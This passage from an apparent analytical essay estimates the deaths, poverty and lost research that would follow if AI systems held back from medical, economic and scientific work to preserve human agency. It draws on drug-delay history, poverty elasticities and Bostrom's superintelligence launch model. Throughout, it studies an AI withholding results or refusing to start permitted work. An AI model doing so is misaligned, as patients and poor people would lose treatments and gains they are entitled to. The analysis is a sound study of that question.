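We can also use this case to check the formula for a late start. Actual coverage ran about three years behind the feasible path. If the feasible programme had started three years late, South Africa would have missed the programme's last three years by the end of 2005. In those years, the programme would have treated 30%, 40% and 50% of those in need. The loss comes to 375,000 lives, only 12% more than the year-by-year estimate.

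People were still waiting for treatment after the South African government adopted a treatment plan in 2003. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans*, a later review, found that uptake had fallen well short of expectations. An AI developer that lifted its restraint might see a similar shortfall if clinics and suppliers had not prepared in the meantime.

The Covid-19 vaccines, by contrast, came unusually fast. In *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination*, Watson and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021 based on official Covid-19 deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the normal number. These figures are close to a direct estimate of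 the deaths a one-year delay would have caused.

The estimate may be much too high. The model had to assume how people would have behaved without vaccines, and many would probably have stayed at home as deaths climbed, by choice or by government order. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination*. They combined infection fatality rates for each age group with assumptions about vaccine protection, and estimated that vaccines saved 2.5 million lives from 2020 to 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 million to 4.0 million. Their method does not simulate the larger waves of infection that might have followed without vaccines, so their estimate may be too low.

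The two central estimates differ by a factor of eight, even though thousands of researchers studied the pandemic while it happened. Nobody observed the world without vaccines, so the estimates depend mostly on assumptions about it. Estimates of what AI would have done for medicine have the same problem and are based on far less data.

Unequal vaccine supply caused further deaths. Watson and colleagues estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021. Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively Modeling the Effects of Increased Global Vaccine Sharing*, estimated that sharing doses more evenly would have saved 1.3 million lives worldwide by the same date. Both figures depend on uncertain death counts in poor countries. The vaccines worked, factories were making billions of doses, and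 much of the remaining delay came from decisions about who should get them first.

The years gained per person are easier to estimate than the number of lives saved. Ioannidis and colleagues put the gain from Covid-19 vaccines at 14.8 million life-years, or about 6 for each life saved, because most of the people saved were old. For HIV treatment in South Africa, the figure for adults was 6.7, because the early drugs worked imperfectly and patients often started them late. Using the GBD figure of 49 life-years lost per average HIV death would have inflated the South African loss among adults about sevenfold. A cure would add more years than those early drugs did, so 6 years per death is a cautious figure for AI medicine and 30 a generous one.

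### When nobody knows yet whether a drug is safe

In both of these cases, people waited for something doctors knew worked. Most drugs an AI proposes would still be unproven. Suppose a drug would prevent 100,000 deaths a year if it worked. A one-year delay after successful trials would result in 100,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented. The same delay before the first human trial, when the drug has about a 6% chance of reaching patients, would result in 6,000 such deaths on average. The loss per drug is therefore largest at the end of the process, but an AI that refuses to start work can still do more harm in total because it holds back many candidates at once.

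Slow drug approval in the United States illustrates the cost of delay when the benefit is uncertain. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) used data from before the law to predict that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without it. They actually introduced about 16. He valued the missing drugs by what patients had been willing to pay for earlier ones, and concluded that the law cost consumers the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on all their drug purchases.

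Peltzman's claim that the law caused the whole decline is weak. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had no such law, and found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, must explain a good part of the drop. Spending on drugs is also a poor measure of their benefit if doctors can't tell which ones work, which was the problem the law was meant to address.

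Later work also counts the harms of speed. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and reviews became much quicker. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth between 140,000 and 310,000 life-years. They put the harm from drugs that companies submitted in this period and later withdrew as unsafe at no more than 56,000 life-years, or 18% to 40% of the gain. However, they derived the gain from drug sales, at $100,000 per life-year, instead of following patients' health, and they left out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

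A single drug can do a great deal of damage. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after a fast-track review, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that 10,000 Americans a year were dying because the FDA had not approved the heart drug practolol. British doctors, who were already prescribing it, then discovered that it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Wardell's broader point still holds, since safer drugs of the same type do prevent deaths after heart attacks. But his estimate, like most estimates of the harm from delay, left out the people the drug would injure.

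How much caution is worthwhile depends on the disease, because a dying patient with no alternative has less to lose from a bad drug. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They concluded that the usual standard of proof is too strict for the deadliest diseases without a treatment, such as pancreatic cancer, and too lenient for some milder ones.

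None of this gives much support to having AI hold back for the sake of human agency. A trial delays a drug to find out whether it will hurt people. If an AI withholds a molecule so that researchers can find it themselves, nobody learns about its side effects in the meantime. The trials still have to follow, and patients face the same risks several years later. The estimates below therefore assume that AI-designed drugs go through the same trials as any others, whether or not AI holds back. If AI saved time by skipping trials, the benefit would be reduced by the harm those trials would have prevented.

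### What one year of waiting costs

According to the formula for a late start, delaying the treatments by one year means losing one year of their full benefit. It is still unclear how much medicine would be delayed if progress were left to people.

The deaths that a delay leaves in place can be compared with those that ordinary progress prevents. The GBD collaborators report that the world's age-adjusted death rate fell from 1,009 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 701.5 in 2023, or about 1.6% a year. Scimex's *New Global Burden of Disease Study* gives a fall of 67% since 1950, which works out at about 1.5% a year. With 60 million deaths a year, one year of ordinary progress prevents a little over 0.9 million of them.

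| Estimate | What arrives one year late | Deaths | Life-years, at 6 per death | Life-years, at 30 per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One year's worth of ordinary progress | 0.9 million | 6 million | 28 million |
| Middle | Ten years' worth | 8.8 million | 53 million | 260 million |
| High | Fifty years' worth | 33 million | 200 million | 980 million |

The low estimate assumes that AI adds only one good year's worth of progress to the normal course of medicine. The loss could be even lower, close to zero, if delays from trials and hospital budgets used up nearly all of AI's head start.

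The middle estimate assumes that AI brings a decade of extra progress. That could mean preventing a third of deaths from cancer and neurological disease, and 15% of deaths from the diseases that need both knowledge and delivery. This would be an enormous achievement, but two-thirds of cancer deaths would still occur, and it would do nothing for children with malaria.

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in a decade. The high estimate uses the lower end, 50 years, and assumes that the treatments reach everyone. The result is still only a little over half of the 62 million that the simple multiplication gives for a year. Getting the full figure requires assuming something like Bostrom's rejuvenation treatments.

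All three estimates assume that medicine caused the whole fall in death rates, although cleaner water, better food and less smoking also contributed. If new medical knowledge accounts for only half of the fall, the estimates drop to about 0.5 million, 4.6 million and 20 million deaths. The world loses a little more than one healthy year to illness for every two life-years it loses to death, so if treatments reduced both in proportion, counting illness would raise the life-year figures calculated at 30 years per death by about half.

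The low estimate seems the most defensible for today's AI, which has yet to produce a fully approved drug. The middle estimate becomes reasonable if AI starts to raise success rates in Phase 2 trials. The high estimate requires AI to find cures for diseases that nobody understands today, and health systems to deliver those cures far more widely than they have delivered the cure for hepatitis C.

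## Estimating the added poverty and the slower research

Health systems are weakest in poor countries, and AI might help people there more by raising their incomes than by finding new drugs. If so, restraint would keep some people there poor for longer. It would also slow research in fields outside medicine.

### Who counts as extremely poor

The World Bank (2026) estimates that more than 824 million people, about one in ten, lived in extreme poverty in 2024, the latest year with enough household surveys for a proper estimate. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) projects 811 million for 2026.

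People count as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day at 2021 purchasing power parity, meaning that everything they consume, including food they grow themselves, would have cost less than $3.00 a day at American prices in 2021. The line is low because it reflects how the poorest countries define poverty, as the World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* explains. It used to be $2.15 at 2017 prices. The switch added 125 million people to the World Bank's count for 2022, although nobody had become poorer.

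A headcount also misses many gains. The average person in extreme poverty lives on about $1.95 a day, compared with $22 for the average person worldwide, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. Someone who goes from $1.95 to $2.90 a day has almost 50% more to live on but still counts as extremely poor.

### From faster growth to fewer poor people

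Economists connect growth and poverty through the *growth elasticity of poverty*, the percentage change in the poverty rate for each 1% rise in average consumption:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta P / P}{\Delta y / y}$$

Here $P$ is the poverty rate and $y$ is average consumption per person. With an elasticity of −2, a 1% rise in $y$ lowers a poverty rate of 10% to 9.8%, not to 8%.

Average consumption worldwide rose by about 70% between 1990 and 2026. Over the same period, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from 2.3 billion to 811 million, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, or from about 43% of the world's population to 10%. These changes give a rough elasticity of −2.8.

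If AI added 2 percentage points a year to growth in the countries where poor people live, and the elasticity were a more cautious −2, the poverty rate would fall by 4% a year. This estimate also assumes that the number of poor people would stay at 811 million without AI. That is slightly optimistic, since the World Bank expects a higher number in 2030 if growth continues at the past decade's pace.

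With full AI effort, 32 million people escape poverty in the first year, and 539 million are still poor after ten years. If AI holds back for the first five years, 661 million are still poor after ten years, which is 122 million more. Over the decade, holding back adds 1.1 billion person-years of extreme poverty.

| Elasticity | Poor after ten years, full AI effort | Poor after ten years, five-year restraint | Extra years in poverty over the decade |
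|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 733 million | 771 million | 0.3 billion |
| −1 | 663 million | 733 million | 0.6 billion |
| −2 | 539 million | 661 million | 1.1 billion |
| −3 | 437 million | 595 million | 1.6 billion |

Losses of this size are plausible. Progress against poverty slowed sharply after 2013, and the World Bank estimates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if the pace of 2000 to 2013 had continued.

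Poverty could also fall faster than in this example. If every country reduced poverty as quickly as South Korea once did, only 1.2% of the world would be extremely poor by 2050, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. The poverty rate would have to fall by more than 8% a year, about twice as fast as in the example and a pace few countries have ever managed.

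### Whether the growth would reach poor people

The elasticity of −2.8 depends a lot on China and India, which grew quickly while many of their people were still poor. Most of the remaining poor live elsewhere. The World Bank expects that by 2030, 87% of them will live in Sub-Saharan Africa, in places affected by conflict and fragility, or both. Between 2019 and 2025, consumption among the poorest people barely grew in Sub-Saharan Africa and fell in the region that stretches from North Africa to Pakistan. If AI mainly enriched software companies in California, world consumption could rise a good deal with almost no effect on poverty.

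The data make this hard to study. In years without surveys, the World Bank has to extrapolate, which requires strong assumptions about how national growth reaches the poor, according to its *Extreme Poverty* page. Some poverty figures therefore rely partly on an assumed relationship between growth and poverty, the same relationship an elasticity is supposed to measure.

There is little direct evidence about AI. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that AI could raise growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries, which are less prepared to use it. In a field experiment in Kenya, Otis and colleagues (2023) gave some of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to their businesses, but owners who had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.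 The adviser ran on GPT-4. Current models are far better, but good advice still doesn't provide credit or paved roads.

Someone might reasonably give the −2 row of the table a one-in-four chance and expect no effect otherwise. A five-year restraint would then add about 280 million expected years in poverty.

### If money is what is missing

Governments could end most extreme poverty by giving people money, although the hope that AI could end poverty often rests on the idea that nobody yet knows how. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost for 23 countries that are home to half the world's poor. Reducing extreme poverty there from 12% of the population to 1% would cost $170 billion a year. For the whole world, the cost would be roughly 0.3% of GDP.

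The estimate takes into account that governments can't see what each household consumes, though they can check things such as what a house is made of or whether it has a refrigerator. Sahoo and colleagues trained an algorithm on household surveys to predict from such clues how much money each household should get. They aimed to shrink the *poverty gap*, the total amount by which poor people fall short of the poverty line, as much as a given budget allowed.

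A September 2026 revision of *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* covers 34 countries with 76% of the world's poor. Using the old poverty line of $2.15 a day, it puts the cost at $211 billion a year for those countries and $304 billion, or 0.28% of GDP, for the world. At the $3.00 line, the cost for the 34 countries rises to $347 billion. If the cost elsewhere rose in proportion, the world total would be about $500 billion a year, which is less than 0.5% of GDP, compared with the 2.2% the world spends on alcoholic drinks.

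So money and political will seem to be the main things missing, though better information would help. If governments knew exactly what every household consumed, $52 billion a year would achieve as much as the $211 billion. AI could supply some of that information, but early results are modest. In Togo, adding satellite data to household surveys lowered the cost by 6%, while replacing the surveys with satellite data raised it by 18%.

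In *End of extreme poverty*, Kharas, Faye and colleagues (2026) call the required sum a rounding error that the world has chosen not to correct. Faye runs GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, so he has a stake in the argument. But the evidence for small programmes is good. A review of 72 programmes found that cash raised incomes and school enrolment, with no sign on average that it discouraged work. In Kenya, transfers worth about 15% of the local economy hardly raised prices.

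National programmes are less certain. In the revised study, eliminating nearly all extreme poverty would cost the average country 16% of its GDP. Much of the money would therefore have to come from abroad, and such large inflows could push up a country's currency and hurt its exporters. Kharas and colleagues admit that nobody has tested such a programme at national scale, and propose a five-year trial in one country, costing about $1 billion a year.

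If poor people mainly lack money and donors won't provide it, better science may do little for them, and holding AI back from research would add little to their poverty. But it could still add some. Although donors could make up any loss, the estimate should reflect what they would actually do, and for decades they haven't given enough to end poverty. If AI-driven growth would reach a family in Niger and no donor will, holding AI back keeps that family poor.

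Cash also can't do everything that growth does. Payments have to be repeated every year, and they don't build roads or train teachers. China went from about a billion people in extreme poverty in 1990 to almost none by 2015, largely through growth. The $3.00-a-day poverty line is also very low. About 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day, and a programme that only raised incomes to $3.00 a day would not help most of them.

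### What a year of research is worth

The benefits of research are hard to trace because many go to people who had no part in it. Competitors copy an invention, other scientists build on it, and some of the inventor's profit is only business taken from someone else. Jones and Summers avoid this problem in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022, first circulated in 2020) by looking at the whole economy.

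Imagine that a country stops all research for a year and then resumes. It saves a year's research budget, but it also misses a year's growth in productivity, so its income is lower in every later year than it would have been. The *social return* is everything society gains per dollar of research, whoever gets it:

$$\frac{\text{benefit}}{\text{cost}} = \frac{g / r}{x / y}$$

Here $g$ is the yearly growth that research produces, $r$ is the discount rate, and $x/y$ is the share of GDP that the country spends on research. With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7% of GDP, each dollar yields about $13.

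That figure assumes that research causes all growth in productivity and that its benefits start immediately. If research causes only half of the growth, the return falls to about $7. If the benefits take ten years to start, it falls to about $8. A summary by the think tank ITIF (2020) gives a range of $4 to $20. These are averages, and an additional dollar may return less if researchers have already picked the best projects. Even so, slower research would do harm unless the return were far lower than these estimates.

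The same reasoning applies to restraint. Suppose AI would add half a percentage point to the yearly growth of world income by speeding up research. World GDP is about $110 trillion, so one year of restraint would cost about $550 billion in the following year. If AI then quickly caught up on the missed discoveries, the loss would end there. But if every later discovery also came a year late, the world would lose $550 billion every year from then on. At a discount rate of 5%, those losses total $11 trillion in today's value, twenty times the loss from a single year.

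The history of PCR, the method laboratories use to copy DNA, shows why delaying one discovery doesn't always delay later work. PCR relies on an enzyme from a bacterium that the microbiologist Thomas Brock and his student Hudson Freeze found in a Yellowstone hot spring in the 1960s. Biochemists didn't start using the enzyme for PCR until the mid-1980s. If Brock and Freeze had found the bacterium five years later, PCR might have arrived at the same time. But geneticists around the world adopted PCR within a few years of its invention, so a delay to PCR itself would have held up much of their work.

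Delays in one field also slow research in others. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Drug designers often need to know a protein's shape. If biologists had kept working out these shapes one at a time without AI, researchers in many other fields would have had to wait too.

Adding up dollars also ignores who gets them. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person already consumes, a dollar does about eleven times as much good for someone living on $1.95 a day as for someone living on $22 a day. A research gain that mostly went to rich countries would then be worth much less than its dollar value suggests.

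### Counting each gain once

Suppose AI helped develop a malaria vaccine that saved 2 million life-years annually and raised yearly earnings by $5 billion, of which $1 billion went to families in extreme poverty. A medical estimate would include the life-years, and a poverty estimate would include the $1 billion. An estimate of the social return to research might include both the life-years, converted to dollars, and the full $5 billion. Adding the three estimates would then count the life-years and the poor families' $1 billion twice.

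To avoid this, we can count all health gains in the medical estimate, poor people's higher incomes in the poverty estimate, and only the remaining $4 billion under research. Jones and Summers treat health as a separate adjustment to their main calculation, so we can leave that adjustment out. Deaths caused by poverty belong in the medical estimate, which already covers deaths from every cause.

The estimates also overlap in two smaller ways. Total GDP rises when a vaccine saves people who then go to work, even if nobody else becomes richer, so income per person is a better measure. GDP also includes spending on drugs and hospitals. If the research estimate includes a new cancer drug's sales and the medical estimate includes the lives it saves, part of the benefit is counted twice.

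### What waits on a discovery

An average return hides large differences between fields. The table compares what a five-year delay might do in some of them.

| Field | Who is waiting | Likely effect of a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments for deadly cancers | Patients with no other option | Many lost life-years |
| Heat-tolerant crops | Farmers, and families who spend much of their income on food | Smaller harvests and higher food prices |
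| Protein structures | Mostly other researchers | Little direct harm, but later drugs for some diseases |
| Pure mathematics | Other mathematicians, and occasionally engineers | Usually little harm for decades |
| Archaeology | People who are curious about the past | They find out later |

Mathematics is the best recent test because AI has already done so much of the work. OpenAI's October release, which the Association for Human Mathematics objected to, contained 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The release solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million reward. But it included a proof of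 the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of a famous statement about how the prime numbers are spread.

The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) describes mathematicians as divided between excitement and alarm. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a human who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Others worried about peer review and graduate students, who are training for work that AI can now do. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of the quasi-Riemann result as science fiction, and that mathematical research would have to change enormously.

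Few of these reactions concern anyone outside mathematics. It is hard to name a patient or a poor family who would have been worse off if people had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in 2046 instead. A proof often changes little in practice because people who need a result can act on it before anyone proves it. In the 1970s, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller designed a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to work only if a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis was true.

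Mathematics can take decades to become useful. In 1917 Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct an object from measurements along lines that pass through it, and doctors used the same idea in 1971 to make the first CT scan of a patient. The physicist Allan Cormack had worked out the mathematics again without knowing about Radon's paper, so the scan had not been waiting on that paper. At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit that starts fifty years from now counts for less than a quarter of the same benefit today, so a five-year delay to it also matters much less than a five-year delay to a benefit that would start now.

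Spillovers within mathematics are faster. Roman Sauer, another contributor to *Proofs and Prompts*, had borrowed a technique from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods, and used it in geometry. He was stunned to find the same technique in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. If the model's results had stayed private, other mathematicians would have had to find these connections themselves.

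However, mathematics could probably make up much of the lost time. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got results on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). After a five-year restraint, a model could work through the backlog in the same way, without waiting for trials or harvests. People would still need time to understand the proofs and find uses for them, and that work could start five years late. But they may need most of that time whenever the proofs arrive, and proofs that nobody understands would do little to speed up inventions like the CT scanner.

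This means that reserving mathematics for people would do less harm than reserving most other fields, though delaying some results would still do harm. A much faster method for scheduling or for training AI models could save money within months. A fast way to factor large numbers would matter even sooner because it would break much of the encryption that protects bank payments, so most people would prefer that discovery to come late.

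## Working out what each year of waiting must be worth

If a year of restraint deprives each person of some healthy life, the agency it protects must be worth at least that much to them to justify waiting. We can estimate the loss with Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He built the model to study delays for safety, but it also applies when the only reason to wait is to leave the work to people.

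Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and counts only people alive today. He presents this as one way of looking at the question and leaves future generations for later work.

### The gamble

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If rejuvenation treatments held everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the average person would have about 1,400 years left, which is roughly 1 divided by 0.0007.

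Suppose people must launch now or never, and launching has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%. Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers the comparison with a patient who has severe heart disease and is considering dangerous surgery, because people who never launch will still die, only later.

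The threshold depends heavily on how much life there is to gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would be two thirds.

### When waiting makes the launch safer

People could also launch the AI later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, while each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch.

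Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The first year of waiting removes about 5 percentage points of risk. That year 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have benefited from an immediate launch, so waiting loses only about 1.25 points. After a little over nine years, the risk is down to 19%. Another year of waiting would remove just under 2 points of risk and lose about 2 points through the deaths of people who would have benefited, so launching is then better than waiting.

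The table gives the best waiting time for a starting risk of 50%, and each column adds an assumption to the one before it.

| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Life also twice as good after launch | Diminishing returns as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
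| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

The best wait is short when safety research goes very fast, because the work is soon done. When research is very slow, waiting achieves little, so without discounting it is better to launch at once. With discounting at 3%, launching at once is no longer best, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future and count for much less against the decades that people already expect to live and would be risking. If life after launch is better, the best launch date becomes earlier again.

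*Diminishing returns* means that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which doubling the amount of life makes it about 67% more valuable instead of 100%. With this curve, people are more cautious and in most cases wait somewhat longer.

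Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system exists, when researchers can test it. He therefore recommends developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing before full deployment. In one scenario with five years of development remaining, the best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20% and about sixteen months if it starts at 50%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that delaying safety research until models are stronger is worthwhile only if stronger models make the research more productive and earlier findings would have gone out of date.

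### A wait that buys only agency

Bostrom does not apply his model to agency, so the calculation below is an adaptation and not a result of his. We set the risk from AI to zero, so that waiting no longer makes anyone safer. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before launch, $m_1$ the rate afterwards and $r$ the discount rate. A year's wait then costs each person

$$\frac{m_0 + r}{m_1 + r} - 1$$

life-years. This follows from Bostrom's formula for discounted life-years. Life after launch is worth $1/(m_1 + r)$ life-years to someone who gets it. By waiting a year, people lose a share $m_0$ of that value because some of them die first, and a share $r$ because it comes later for everyone else. In return they get the year they live through in the meantime, which is the 1 at the end. (For a wait of several years the cost per year is slightly lower, since fewer people are still alive to bear it.)

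Without discounting, a person who waits a year gives up 2.5% of 1,400 years, or 35 years, and gets one year back, for a net loss of 34 years. At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years count as only about 33. The person gives up 5.5% of that, or 1.79 years, and again gets one year back, so the net loss is 0.79 years. The table shows how the loss changes with life expectancy after launch.

| Life expectancy after launch | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% |
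|---|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 60 years | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 years | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 1,400 years | 34 | 1.5 | 0.79 |

Each figure is a break-even value. If it is 0.18, keeping the work must make a year 18% better for the average person than it would be without the work. If it is 34, one year with the work must be worth as much as 35 ordinary years, and no job could make a year that valuable.

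The answer varies so much because the model multiplies a small yearly chance of death by the loss that death would cause. Without discounting, the loss from waiting a year is one fortieth of the years to be gained, since one person in forty dies before the launch. That is 34 years if the gain is 1,360 years, and half a year if the gain is 20. Discounting matters most when the gain is largest, because at a 3% rate, a year of life a century from now counts for only about 5% as much as a year today. Even a 0.1% rate would cut the 34 years to 14.

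The cost of waiting can depend heavily on whether life gets better as well as longer. If life after launch lasted 60 years and were twice as good, the cost at a 3% discount rate would rise from 0.18 to 1.4 life-years. No discount rate could bring it below 1, because people would miss the better life during the year of waiting. Delaying an AI that ended chronic pain or poverty would therefore have a large welfare cost even if the AI added few years to anyone's life.

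### A death rate that is too high for a short wait

The model's yearly death rate of 2.5% is too high for a wait of a year or two. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, it would mean 205 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 60 million. The average person has roughly 40 years left, but most of the deaths come late in that period. Without discounting, waiting one year for a 1,400-year life means losing 9 life-years at the actual death rate of about 0.73%, instead of 34. With a 3% discount rate, the loss is 0.21 life-years instead of 0.79.

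For less dramatic medical advances, the estimates based on causes of death are a safer guide. By these estimates, the world would lose 6 million to 980 million life-years from a one-year delay, before discounting, or an average of six hours to six weeks per person alive. Even six weeks is only about a quarter of the half-year loss in the model when life expectancy afterwards is 60. This is because 0.8% of people lose 60 years each in the model, while 0.4% lose 30 years each in the highest estimate based on causes of death.

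The break-even value depends mainly on what the AI could do. If it could stop ageing, agency would have to be worth months or years of life per person for each year of waiting. If it would only speed up ordinary drug development, a few days might be enough. But these figures are averages over the whole population, including the many people whose work AI would not have changed.

### Why the wait might never end

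In the safety model, people eventually launch because the risk keeps falling, which leaves less to gain from waiting. An agency model with constant death rates has no such end point. If a year of people doing the work themselves is worth more than the welfare lost by waiting, the same is true of every later year. If it is worth less, it is best not to wait at all. Someone who wants to delay AI's work for five years has to explain why each of those years is worth more than the sixth.

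The wait might end because researchers need only a few years to finish projects or find other work they care about, after which restraint would do less for them. People's own progress could also end it by leaving less for AI to add. Suppose researchers raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 50 without AI, and AI could still raise it only to 60. The undiscounted loss from another year of waiting would fall from 0.5 life-years to 0.2. But that smaller loss is a reason to extend a wait that has already begun, not a reason to begin one.

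Bostrom worries that a safety pause could become a permanent ban without anyone choosing it. He notes that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group may have its own reasons to delay the launch. The danger seems greater when the pause is meant to protect people's agency, since no test could show that people have had enough meaningful work.

### What the model leaves out

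Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's policy recommendations reckless. He objects that the analysis reduces what people want to their own well-being, ignoring those who care about future generations. It also never mentions consent, which he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give before anyone builds superintelligence. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000.

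That is a plausible guess, and Bostrom's allowance for diminishing returns falls far short of it. Even with that allowance, if the risk that AI kills everyone starts at 20% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait in his model is four days.

People made similar objections on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper and answered some of them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, compared the paper's outlook to that of someone who wants to live and doesn't mind killing others to do so. He also argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a better view, and that complicated questions are easier to study one part at a time. He added that the 97% threshold concerns only whether life expectancy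 goes up, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable.

Häggström and another commenter, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, suspect a *motte-and-bailey*, in which an author makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticized. Here the bold claim would be that people should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. Bostrom conceded that readers might well use the paper that way. He writes in the paper that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, but he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this depends on whose interests count.

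The objection about the gamble applies only weakly to the agency calculation, which includes no risk from AI. A patient who waits for a safe treatment so that others can keep their work doesn't avoid a gamble by waiting.

Omitted values are a much more serious problem for it, since agency is one of them. Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children, which favours waiting, is roughly cancelled by concern for ageing parents, which favours speed. He thinks AI could help people understand the world a great deal by explaining things better, and he notes that most people already don't understand how most technology works. This is a good answer for someone who wants to know how a treatment works, but a weaker one for a researcher who wanted to discover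 it.

The calculation is still useful if it leaves out a value such as agency. The break-even figure is the amount that value must exceed to justify waiting, and anyone who thinks agency is worth more than that can explain why.

One commenter tested how a little concern for others would change the results. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, a purely self-interested person would wait eight months, while a person willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations would wait eleven years. If AI posed no risk and people gave up the same share for agency, they could wait only about four years. This wait is shorter because nothing offsets the loss from delay, whereas safety research offsets part of it by making a later launch more likely to succeed.

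### Whether 1,400 years is a fair input

Several commenters thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and one pointed out that a million or a billion would have favoured an immediate launch even more. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that launching can raise life expectancy even at high risk. He added that his later models, which include discounting and diminishing returns, do not favour launching at once in all but extreme cases, even if people could live for a billion years.

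The agency formula behaves the same way. Without discounting, replacing 1,400 with a million would raise the loss from a year's wait from 34 life-years to about 25,000. At a 3% discount rate, it would rise only from 0.79 to 0.83. The undiscounted figure therefore depends almost entirely on a guess about how long people could live, whereas at 3% it matters only whether AI would end ageing or merely slow it.

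Others doubted that everyone would benefit. If only the 3,000 or so billionaires got the treatments, average life expectancy would hardly change. Another commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely longevity medicine is to succeed without superintelligence. He models a sharp fall in death rates before launch, which makes longer waits worthwhile, but gives it no probability. Both doubts reduce the loss from waiting. For someone who gives AI a 10% chance of leading to 1,400-year lives for everyone, and otherwise expects no gain, the 0.79 falls to about 0.08.

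### If future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers everyone who might ever live. He estimates that if humanity could one day settle the galaxies around our own, each second of delay would lose the potential for more than 10 trillion human lives, which seems to be an overwhelming reason to hurry.

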